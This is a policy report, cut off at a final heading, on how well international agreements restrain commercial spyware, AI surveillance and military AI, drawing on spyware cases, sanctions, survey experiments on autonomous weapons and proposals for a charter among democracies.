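The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and is older than the other agreements. Unlike them, it works through national export controls. Its 42 members agree on a list of weapons and sensitive civilian goods, and each then requires companies to get a licence to export them. The arrangement is not legally binding, but the national laws that apply the list are. Members added phone-interception equipment in 2012. A year later they added internet surveillance systems and the equipment and software used to create, deliver or control intrusion software. Face recognition is not on the list.

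Each member government decides for itself which export licences to grant, and membership does not guarantee caution. Greece confirmed in December 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, to export to Madagascar. Members can also take years to apply what they have agreed. American officials proposed rules on intrusion software in 2015, but security researchers objected that the rules would also restrict defensive work, and the final version took effect only in March 2022.

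Changes to the list need consensus, and Russia is a member, so strict new controls on AI surveillance seem unlikely to be added. China and Israel are not members, although Israel bases its own controls on the list. Governments can still make better use of existing rules, and *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is meant to help supporters of the Pall Mall Code do that.

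German prosecutors have shown that the controls can hurt a company. They investigated FinFisher, a Munich spyware maker, over unlicensed sales to Turkey and seized its assets. The company filed for insolvency in 2022, and the prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. Their case rested on German and EU export law, which had made the Wassenaar list legally binding.

### Whether signatories broke their promises

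In most of Europe's spyware scandals, the spying began before these agreements existed, although critics often treat the scandals as proof that the agreements failed. The table omits the Wassenaar Arrangement because it covers only exports, and the Freedom Online Coalition's principles because their three areas of concern do not include phone hacking.

| Case | When it happened | What the government had endorsed by then |
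|---|---|---|
| Poland, Pegasus | 2017–22 | Nothing |
| Hungary, Pegasus | About 2018–21 | Nothing |
| Greece, Predator on a journalist's phone | 2021 | Nothing |
| Italy, spyware on a Sea-Watch spokesperson's phone | 2021 | Nothing |
| Italy, Paragon | Known infections in 2024 and early 2025 | Pall Mall declaration |
| United States, Paragon contract | Signed September 2024 | Joint statement, export code, Pall Mall declaration |
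| United States, same contract resumed | August 2025 | The same texts and the Pall Mall Code |

Polish agencies used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to Poland's prosecutor general. One of them was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running an opposition election campaign. Brejza told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the hackers took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of some of them. Poland signed the joint statement in March 2024, three months after a new government took office. The change of government presumably explains both the signature and the inquiries into Pegasus, though the criminal investigations are moving slowly.

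On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, of illegally accessing computer systems and other offences. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis had waited almost five years for the ruling. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

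In November 2026, two weeks after Italy endorsed the Pall Mall guidelines for companies, Biselli (2026) reported in *„Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie“* that analysts had found sophisticated spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokesperson for the sea-rescue group Sea-Watch. The seven intrusions took place in 2021, according to Zazoom's *Sea-Watch spiata la portavoce Giorgia Linardi ai tempi del governo Draghi* (2026). Italy had a different government then, so the timing of the news does not show hypocrisy.

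The Paragon case is less clear-cut. In January 2025 WhatsApp told roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon. The targets included Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who help to rescue migrants at sea, and Francesco Cancellato, the editor of a news site. Italy had joined the Pall Mall declaration a year earlier but did not endorse the Code until April 2025. The Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee found that Italian agencies had spied on the two activists lawfully, which the activists dispute. It found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato, and it remains unclear who did.

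Italy kept to the declaration if the committee is right that the surveillance was legal and had some oversight, but not if the activists are right. The declaration gives nobody the power to decide between them. Paragon and the Italian government ended their contracts in 2025 and gave different accounts of who had wanted to end them.

Governments' treatment of victims is a better test of the Code than the original spying, because it has continued since the Code was issued. Under the Code, governments should, "where necessary", provide procedures for people seeking redress, including access to effective remedies. Hungary supports the Code, but Hungarian victims still cannot learn who spied on them or why, because the authorities cite national security. Authorities in Spain, which was not among the Code's first 25 supporters, do the same. Hungary's conduct looks like the clearest departure from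 a promise among these cases. However, the Code applies "subject to national legal frameworks", and Hungary could argue that its secrecy law is part of such a framework.

Violante (2026), in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*, reported in June that Paragon had not answered requests that Italian prosecutors had sent through Israel. Israel does not support the Code, but the United States does. Because an American investment fund now owns Paragon, the US government could in principle press the company to reply.

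The most direct test of the promises is the American contract with Paragon, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed for $2 million in September 2024. Within weeks the White House stopped work to check whether the deal complied with President Biden's March 2023 executive order. The order bars agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused, for instance against activists. ICE lifted the stop-work order on 30 August 2025, after the Italian affair became public. In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters asked the agency to explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

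Buying Graphite did not breach the joint statement or the Code, since both permit spyware with safeguards. Whether ICE has adequate safeguards is not public, which is what Peters wanted to find out. But the executive order held up the contract for almost 11 months, and it could do so because it bound the agency under American law. Biden signed it three days before the joint statement came out, so the statement did not cause it. (Officials had found that spyware had targeted at least 50 American government employees abroad, which was reason enough.)

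ICE also uses tools that these agreements hardly cover. It has set aside $96 million over five years for Cellebrite software that extracts data from phones, up from $35.5 million under its 2019 deal, according to *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026). Officers must have the phone in hand to use the software, so it falls outside the Pall Mall definition of spyware, which requires remote access. Since 2025 ICE agents have also used an app called Mobile Fortify to compare people's faces with government databases. The Freedom Online Coalition's principles do cover face recognition, but they are voluntary, and the United States could withdraw instead of breaking them. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave the coalition, along with 65 other international bodies.

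Selection is a problem here as well. Of the five EU countries whose spyware victims Rijtano interviewed, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Spain had not signed the joint statement by September 2024, and Poland had signed only after its government changed. This was partly circumstantial, since Hungary was not invited to the summits at which the statement was launched. Still, a researcher who compared signatories with other European democracies that year would find less spyware abuse among the signatories, and would be wrong to credit the statement for the difference.

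### Sanctions, purchase rules and court cases

Most of the measures that have clearly cost spyware companies money rest on binding national law, and most are American. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods or software. Later that month Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. The list worked better against Sandvine, a Canadian company whose network equipment Egypt had used for censorship. The department listed Sandvine in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company had left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more.

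The export code played some part in this policy. When the United States adopted the code, it amended its export regulations to make protecting human rights an explicit ground for listing a company, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) explains. But NSO was already on the list by then, and the same administration wrote the regulation and led the work on the code, so it probably would have made the change without the code.

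The United States also imposed penalties on individuals. On 5 February 2024, the day before the first Pall Mall conference, it announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and by April it had applied the policy to 13 people. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and several Intellexa companies in March and on more of their associates in September. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found new Predator servers within months of the first sanctions, so the business had not closed. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the people.

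The Code includes financial and travel restrictions among the measures governments should consider. The United States used such restrictions against the spyware trade in 2024, before the Code existed, and no other supporter is known to have used them as much.

Private lawsuits have added to the pressure on NSO. WhatsApp sued the company in California for hacking about 1,400 users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge cut that to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The order may hurt NSO more than the damages, since a product that cannot attack the world's most popular messaging app is worth less to a police force. NSO appealed, and American investors bought control of the company that month.

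Some spyware companies have closed. QuaDream, an Israeli firm, reportedly shut down in April 2023, days after researchers exposed its spyware. Others change names or countries. Candiru has had several names, and Intellexa worked through companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware market across 42 countries, and a 2025 update counted 561 in 46. Better research explains part of that rise, but there is no sign that the market has shrunk.

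Governments are also the industry's customers. Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* argues that they should start curbing spyware's spread by changing what they buy themselves. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-extraction tools between 2011 and 2023, and 30 of them were democracies. If all 30 refused to buy from any company that sold to abusive governments, such a company would lose up to 41% of its known government customers, and probably a larger share of its revenue, since democracies tend to be richer. The Pall Mall Code only commits its supporters to "exploring" a ban on irresponsible sellers.

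In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) calls for states to work towards a binding, enforceable framework. The record so far supports binding rules, but the rules that hurt companies were national ones. A treaty that left enforcement to the governments that use spyware might do no better than the Code.

### How AI surveillance has spread

In 2019 Feldstein published an index of AI surveillance in 176 countries, compiled mostly from news reports and company documents. At least 75 of them used AI surveillance, including 64 that used face recognition. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and American companies supplied 32. Liberal democracies were more likely to use the technology (51%) than closed autocracies (37%), probably because they could more easily afford it. A 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, or 54%, up from 43% in the 2019 index.

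The index does not measure how much surveillance a country carries out, so a country with face recognition at one airport counts the same as China. Some of the 22 added countries may also have had the technology in 2019 without any journalist noticing. Still, the figures suggest that AI surveillance was common before governments wrote most of these agreements, so an agreement reached in 2023 was too late to stop its initial spread.

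For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected data on 1,636 AI export deals involving 136 importing countries. Chinese companies had made 201 face recognition deals and American companies 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the Chinese systems, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so China's general trade links with autocracies do not explain the pattern.

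The study measures imports by the number of deals, not the number of cameras, and it can't show that the imports made any country more repressive. A government that fears protests may buy face recognition and jail its opponents in the same year, but it might have jailed them without the technology.

An earlier paper by the same four economists, *AI-tocracy*, offers stronger evidence of cause and effect, though only within China. They matched about 9,000 incidents of unrest with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more face recognition. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect where police had bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, including products for commercial customers.

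### Whether surveillance is a race

Beraja and colleagues' results are consistent with governments buying surveillance technology because they fear their own people rather than a rival state. Feldstein did find that 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used AI surveillance, but this could be because rich countries buy more of most things. Whether surveillance is a race depends on which of three kinds of competition the term refers to.

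Foreign intelligence is the kind of surveillance that most resembles an arms race. If one country's spies learn to read another's diplomatic messages, the other has reason to improve both its defences and its own spying. None of the surveillance agreements limits this competition, and the Pall Mall Code expressly accepts hacking for national security and defence. The major powers also build many of their own surveillance tools and need no commercial supplier. The agreements could, however, slow the spread of such tools to smaller states that can't build them, which would protect American and European officials as well as activists. This shared interest may be why so many governments with active spy agencies endorsed the agreements.

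Competition in exports works differently because companies want sales and their governments want jobs and influence. A country that refuses an export licence may just send the customer to a rival. According to Martin, participants in the Pall Mall Process complained that Britain and France were restricting other states' access to hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

A partial agreement can still help. If a ministry has $5 million for spyware, companies in six countries might sell it the means to hack 100 phones for that price. If four of those countries refuse licences, the remaining sellers may charge twice as much, and the ministry can hack only 50. How well this works depends on which countries don't join. Of the 74 governments in Feldstein and Kot's count, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it, so Israel's licensing decisions matter more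 than those of most signatories put together. China holds the equivalent position in face recognition. Neither country has endorsed any of the texts that governments have issued since 2023.

Governments that use surveillance for domestic control are hardly racing each other. A government that hacks its own journalists' phones gets the same benefit whatever other governments do to theirs. Agreements to limit such spying therefore avoid one of the main obstacles to military agreements, because a state can stop on its own without falling behind a rival or having to inspect anyone else.

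A government that spies on its own people loses almost nothing if other governments start spying on theirs. The usual means of enforcing an agreement, the fear that other states will respond to a violation by breaking it too, therefore cannot sustain a promise not to spy domestically, even if violations are likely to be detected. If Sweden proved that Hungary had hacked a Hungarian reporter, for example, Sweden would still have nothing useful to withhold under the agreement.

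Enforcement has to come mostly from within each country, through courts, journalists, elections and the officials who approve purchases. International texts could help a little. A Polish prosecutor or a Greek judge can cite the Code as evidence of what responsible governments do, and a minister who wants tighter rules can cite it when a spy agency resists. Hardly anyone could use it this way in countries without independent courts, and most of those countries have not endorsed the texts.

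Domestic surveillance can still contribute to the other kinds of competition. Chinese police contracts helped companies develop software that they could sell elsewhere, so a government that buys cameras to watch its own cities may also strengthen its exporters. Domestic procurement rules could limit that effect, but the governments that buy the most have shown little interest in adopting them.

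## Surveys and experiments on promises, rivals and public support

Governments might keep military promises, like promises about domestic spying, partly because of public pressure at home. That would require voters to disapprove when their government broke a non-binding promise, and to keep disapproving after they learned that a rival was arming. Researchers have tested versions of both conditions in surveys, mostly in the United States, but the best experiments on broken promises concern climate policy rather than weapons.

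### Whether voters punish a broken promise

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it. Its targets are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the AI declarations. For *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine that the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged a 25% cut, or refused to join. Everyone read that the agreement carried no penalties. Respondents then chose between doing nothing and passing laws that would achieve the cut at a cost of $32 a month per household. Of those who imagined the pledge, 78% chose the laws, compared with 64% of those who imagined a refusal to join.

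A gain of 14 percentage points is large for an unenforced promise, though the experiment's design may exaggerate it. The comparison group read about a government that had publicly refused to pledge, not one that had said nothing. People in the pledge group also read that doing nothing would violate the pledge. Voters seldom get such a clear reminder about a defence programme.

The same research gives some support to campaigners' fear that voluntary texts on AI will replace a treaty. Tingley and Tomz found that when a government pledged to meet a low target, the pledge made modest policies look acceptable and reduced support for stronger ones.

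In a second experiment, *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), the same two political scientists told 2,884 Americans that the United States had pledged a 25% cut. They varied what the government did next and whether "many countries" said it should be ashamed.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
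| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its whole promise was only 9 points more popular than one that kept a fifth of it. When other countries criticised only the government that fell short, the difference grew to about 30 points. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, so limiting an AI declaration to allies would not obviously make criticism more effective.

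The 22-point drop for the half-hearted government depended on a precise promise, since anyone could see that 5% was less than 25%. A government that has promised "appropriate" testing can nearly always say that it has kept its word, and in the experiment criticism barely lowered approval when the government had kept its promise. Everyone in the groups with foreign criticism also read about that criticism. If only one voter in ten heard that other countries had criticised an army's targeting software, the average drop would be about 2 points instead of 22. These figures are for approval of the policy, and Tingley and Tomz expect smaller effects on approval of particular politicians.

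Governments can also limit the damage. When the imaginary government apologised and promised to do more later, criticism reduced its support by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle did little to limit the loss. Morse and Pratt (2022) propose in *Strategies of Contestation* that governments accused of breaking international law appeal to whichever part of their image their supporters value: morality, performance, lawfulness or allegiance. A defence minister could say, for example, that fielding a drone early had saved soldiers' lives.

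People who already have an opinion on a policy may care little whether it breaks a promise. Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?*, a survey experiment on trade agreements, found that respondents who favoured or opposed free trade reacted only weakly to news that their leader had broken an agreement. Those with no opinion on trade reacted more strongly. If the same holds for military AI, a leader who broke a promise by fielding a popular weapon would have little to fear from the weapon's supporters, and its opponents would have objected anyway.

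None of these experiments compares a broken treaty with a broken informal pledge that has the same content. They suggest that an unenforced promise can affect public opinion, but do not show how much more a legally binding one would. The distinction may matter less to voters than to lawyers, since few people know which of their government's commitments are binding.

### Whether a rival's weapons cancel support for restraint

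Polls usually find more opposition to autonomous weapons than support. Charli Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) describes a 2013 survey in which a majority of Americans opposed them. A December 2020 survey by the polling company Ipsos, commissioned by a campaign for a ban, found 62% opposed and 21% in favour (Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021)). Campaigners have used such figures to argue that these weapons offend the public conscience, which a long-standing clause in the law of war refers to.

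Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm this opposition was. Support rose among participants who read that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they would protect American troops. Horowitz later told The Colgate Maroon-News, a student newspaper, that people's moral qualms also went away if adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

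Carpenter objected that the experiment tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. In a reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz said that testing strong opposition required arguments that challenged it, but agreed that describing the weapons as worse than others would probably increase opposition. The participants were also a convenience sample, so they did not represent the public. The experiment therefore showed that opinion could change, but was a poor guide to where it would settle after a real debate with arguments on both sides.

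Recent polling suggests that a rival's weapons still matter. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan nonprofit, released a poll of Americans on AI weapons. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, give the results:

| Should the United States develop autonomous AI weapons? | Support | Oppose |
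|---|---|---|
| No condition given | 39% | 48% |
| If other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

The condition turned a 9-point deficit into a 21-point lead. But Gallup compared answers to two questions instead of giving different information to randomly chosen groups, and people who hear the second question may guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds. Support rose by 14 points, which is also the size of the Paris pledge's effect, but the two can't be assumed to cancel out because one concerns paying for energy and the other concerns weapons.

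The shift also suggests that many opinions on the subject are weak. Since 87% of Gallup's respondents took a side on the first question, Chaudoin's result would mean that only about 13% of Americans are likely to care much about a broken promise on AI weapons. But if one extra clause can change so many answers, the number open to persuasion is probably larger. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends partly on moral conviction, so people who object on principle may be harder to persuade.

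A better test comes from *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans that included an experiment. Participants who read that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons were more supportive of such weapons, but competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A sample of that size could miss a shift of a few points, but there was no sign that support for limits collapsed.

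These answers are compatible. If many voters have the preferences of the assurance game, a rival's build-up makes it harder for a government to hold back alone but leaves it free to negotiate. That makes declarations less likely to succeed if they ask each state to restrain itself whatever others do, but gives somewhat better prospects to agreements that the main rivals would join.

News that *allies* were developing the weapons also raised support, and fear of attack does not easily explain this. People may take an ally's programme as evidence that the weapons are useful or respectable. If so, a declaration by many friendly governments on how to use military AI responsibly could make the public more comfortable with buying it, though nobody in the study read such a declaration.

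Surveys on nuclear weapons also find that people can distrust a rival and still want an agreement with it. In Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), almost 90% of respondents in five countries approved of the idea of a new arms control deal with China. More than a third in each country thought the chance that China would cheat was the best argument against negotiating one. Approving of the idea was easy, however, because respondents did not have to accept inspectors or give up any weapons.

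In an American poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, only 21% supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. While 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that fire without human involvement, 53% were very concerned about other nations using AI against the United States. Republicans were more likely to be very concerned about other nations' use of AI (55%) than about such weapons (49%), while Democrats were more likely to be very concerned about the weapons (63%) than about other nations (55%). A government could therefore find public support for either caution or speed, depending on which fear it talked about.

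Very broad public majorities may constrain governments least. *New Poll*, written by Rocco for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. The Pentagon already promises "appropriate levels of human judgment" while allowing weapons that choose their own targets, so it could tell most of these people that it agrees with them.

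### Results from other countries

Earlier experiments often used terrorists as the target, and American reactions to a particular enemy may not be typical. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

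This is consistent with the American results, because the experiment varied the enemy's identity, not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons. It also suggests that evidence about errors could move opinion in rival countries in the same direction. Publishing test failures might make a government's own voters more cautious, which gives the government another reason to keep them secret.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has the widest recent data, from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7. In every country, the lowest score went to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but only in Britain was its average (3.89) below the scale's midpoint of 4. Analysing satellite images and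 recommending evacuation routes were much less controversial.

The survey included no experiment, so it can show which attitudes go together but not what would change them. Three of its results still bear on arms races:

- People who saw more danger in AI in general were slightly more favourable to its military use, by 0.10 points for each extra point of perceived risk, after allowing for their other attitudes. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. People may want AI weapons because they think AI is dangerous and assume that rivals will have it, as in a security dilemma, or they may simply regard it as important in every way.
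- Distrust of Russia went with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. The effect was small. In Finland, someone with no trust in Russia would score only about 0.3 points higher than an otherwise similar person with complete trust.
- People with more confidence in international rules were also more favourable to military AI, again by 0.10 points. Like the governments that endorse declarations while buying drones, they apparently see no conflict between the two.

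The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society, with each additional point on the scale predicting an increase of 0.45 points. Public views of military AI may therefore change more with people's experience of civilian AI than with summits.

### Officials and the influence of public opinion

Voters can restrain a government only if officials pay attention to them. *Atomic responsiveness* describes an experiment on British members of parliament and on British and American government employees who worked on policy. Participants considered scenarios that varied in how much the public supported a nuclear strike. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse a nuclear strike on an enemy that had no nuclear weapons.

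So officials seem to respond to public opinion, but in this experiment it made them less restrained. If news of Chinese autonomous weapons raised American support for building them, officials' response could speed up an arms race. But the experiment was about using nuclear weapons, and officials may respond less to opinion about procurement, which most voters never hear about.

Officials also influence public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* summarises work by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who argue that most people know little about arms control and take cues from experts and politicians. A president could probably build public support either for an agreement or for abandoning it. Public opinion is therefore a weak independent check on a leader's promises, unless opposition politicians or retired generals give people a different view.

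### A direct test of a declaration

None of these experiments covers the REAIM texts, the Political Declaration, or any other government promise on military AI. They do not cover promises about surveillance either, although 76% of the Americans in Rocco's poll were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one-third of their participants that the government had endorsed a voluntary declaration on testing AI weapons, another third that it had ratified a treaty with the same rules, and the rest that it had promised nothing. All participants would then learn that the government had skipped the tests, and half of each group would learn that a rival had deployed similar weapons. If approval fell as much after a broken declaration as after a broken treaty, voters would care little whether a promise was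 legally binding. If approval fell only when the rival had not armed, voters would not punish a government for breaking its promise during an arms race.

The sample would need to be large. With 500 people in each of the six groups, a difference between two groups would have to be about 6 points to stand out from chance, and a change in that difference would have to be about 9 points. If breaking a promise lowered a government's approval by 14 points, but by only 7 when a rival had the weapons, researchers would need nearly 800 people per group, or about 4,700 in all, for that 7-point change just to reach the usual margin of error.

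Even a perfect survey would measure reactions only to broken promises that the public knows about, because the researcher tells participants about the breach. In practice, an army can skip a test without telling anyone. Surveys are also less informative about autocracies, where leaders do not depend on winning fair elections and people may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The Chinese results are useful evidence of public opinion in China, but weak evidence of what would restrain its government.

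A war game with serving officers could come closer to real wartime decisions. Half the teams could play under a promise to keep a person in control of every strike, and the organisers could record how many abandoned it once the other side began firing faster. The players would know that nobody would die if they kept the promise and lost, so they might keep it longer than they would in a war.

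## Whether a charter among democracies could bind its members

Broad agreements on AI require little partly because they have to suit governments that distrust each other. A smaller group might require more of its members. Under a democratic charter, democracies would accept common limits on military and surveillance AI as a condition of belonging to a group. Democracies have courts, journalists and opposition parties that can expose a breach, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that open societies should find it easier than others to reach agreements with each other. But the governments involved in the European spyware scandals were all elected, which is a reason not to rely on these advantages.

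### The proposals

The most detailed recent proposals come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He says no democracy should use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Existing law may not prevent these uses. For example, the US government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution, and AI could now infer each citizen's loyalties from the recordings. Amodei would therefore support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

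Amodei wants close oversight of fully autonomous weapons and AI for military strategy, but not an outright ban, because both have legitimate uses. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Once democracies had limited themselves, they could use the precedent to create an international taboo, and the law might treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

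In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition alongside the limits. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards. These would include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, a requirement that such weapons respond to court orders and legislation, and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. But Amodei does not say who would decide whether a member had broken the conditions, or what would follow, and each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

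Earlier proposals also made no provision for a member that changed after joining. In 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that 12 "techno-democracies", including India and Israel, form an informal group. The Alliance of Democracies' *Copenhagen Charter*, written before President Biden's first Summit for Democracy, called for common technology standards and an "economic Article 5", under which democracies could retaliate together against economic coercion. Its drafters thought signing it could be a condition of attending the summit, which would have tested governments only at entry.

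Governments have meanwhile begun working together on the AI supply chain without a charter. In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica declaration, under which partner countries cooperate to secure chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Two non-democracies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined within weeks.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is not a charter of democracies either. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine a day later; both lists include Bahrain. The companies that signed promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, and all signatories promise to publish test results that are not sensitive.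 The text has no deadlines and, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), no shared risk limits. Companies are to follow the safety standards that each country's own authorities set or recognise. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent tasks, but Canada's copy does not. The signatories made no promises about military AI or surveillance.

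Democracies could make a charter bind its members in four main ways. They could write it into domestic law, review each other's compliance, suspend members that break it, or take away those members' benefits. Governments have tried all four in other fields.

### Domestic law

If a member writes the limits into its own law, a citizen can sue the government for breaking them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Rotenberg, 2025) reproduces the text and its official commentary. Each party to the treaty must protect its democratic institutions from misuse of AI, give people an effective way to complain about violations of their rights, and set up independent oversight. It must also consider whether some uses need a ban.

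Most of what a democratic charter would cover falls outside this treaty. The treaty completely excludes national defence, and it lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake, but each government is the first to judge whether it is. Hungary has already cited national security to withhold information from spyware victims, and any government that crossed Amodei's first red line would probably cite it too.

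The remaining duties are flexible. According to the commentary, a party can comply by keeping existing laws, or even through guidance that is not legally binding. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, report on their own progress and can leave on three months' notice. So the treaty ranks high on obligation but low on precision and delegation.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in October 2026 that 20 states, including the United States, and the European Union had signed. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

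Negotiators could have written a narrower exemption. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights does cover surveillance for national security. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the convention. The court allowed bulk interception but required safeguards such as independent approval. The case shows that an outside court can limit a democracy's spying, though slowly. The first applicants went to court in 2013, and Britain had replaced the law they challenged by the time they won.

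Secrecy can also keep courts from hearing a case. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance, by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden leaked documents about several surveillance programmes, including the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which gave other plaintiffs the proof they needed to challenge that programme. An appeals court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and within weeks Congress voted to end it. A charter would be stronger if members had to let people sue without proving that someone had watched them, as the European court does in some cases.

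### Peer review

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, reviews how well governments fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Assessors from other countries read a government's laws, visit to see whether banks and police apply them, and publish ratings. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list". Foreign banks often look harder at transactions with these countries, which makes business slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

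Malta went on the list in June 2021. Its government promised better information on who owned companies and more work on tax evasion, and it left the list a year later. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on anonymous companies, but it never went on the list, partly because its overall record was good. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies.

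The FATF shows that soft law can change what governments do if others have a reason to punish those that don't comply. Banks avoid the countries it lists because they fear fines and losses, so no government needs to organise a boycott. AI companies have no similar reason to avoid a government that spies on its citizens, and such a government may be one of their best customers. Charter members could create one by tying export licences for chips to a reviewer's rating.

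Reviewers would also need access to evidence. FATF assessors can learn a lot from laws, court records and interviews with regulators, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to show foreign officials what it does with intercepted messages. Reviewers could still check whether the required laws exist, whether a judge has to approve surveillance, and how many requests judges refuse. A government could pass this review while secretly breaking the charter, but it would have to deceive its own judges.

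### Suspension

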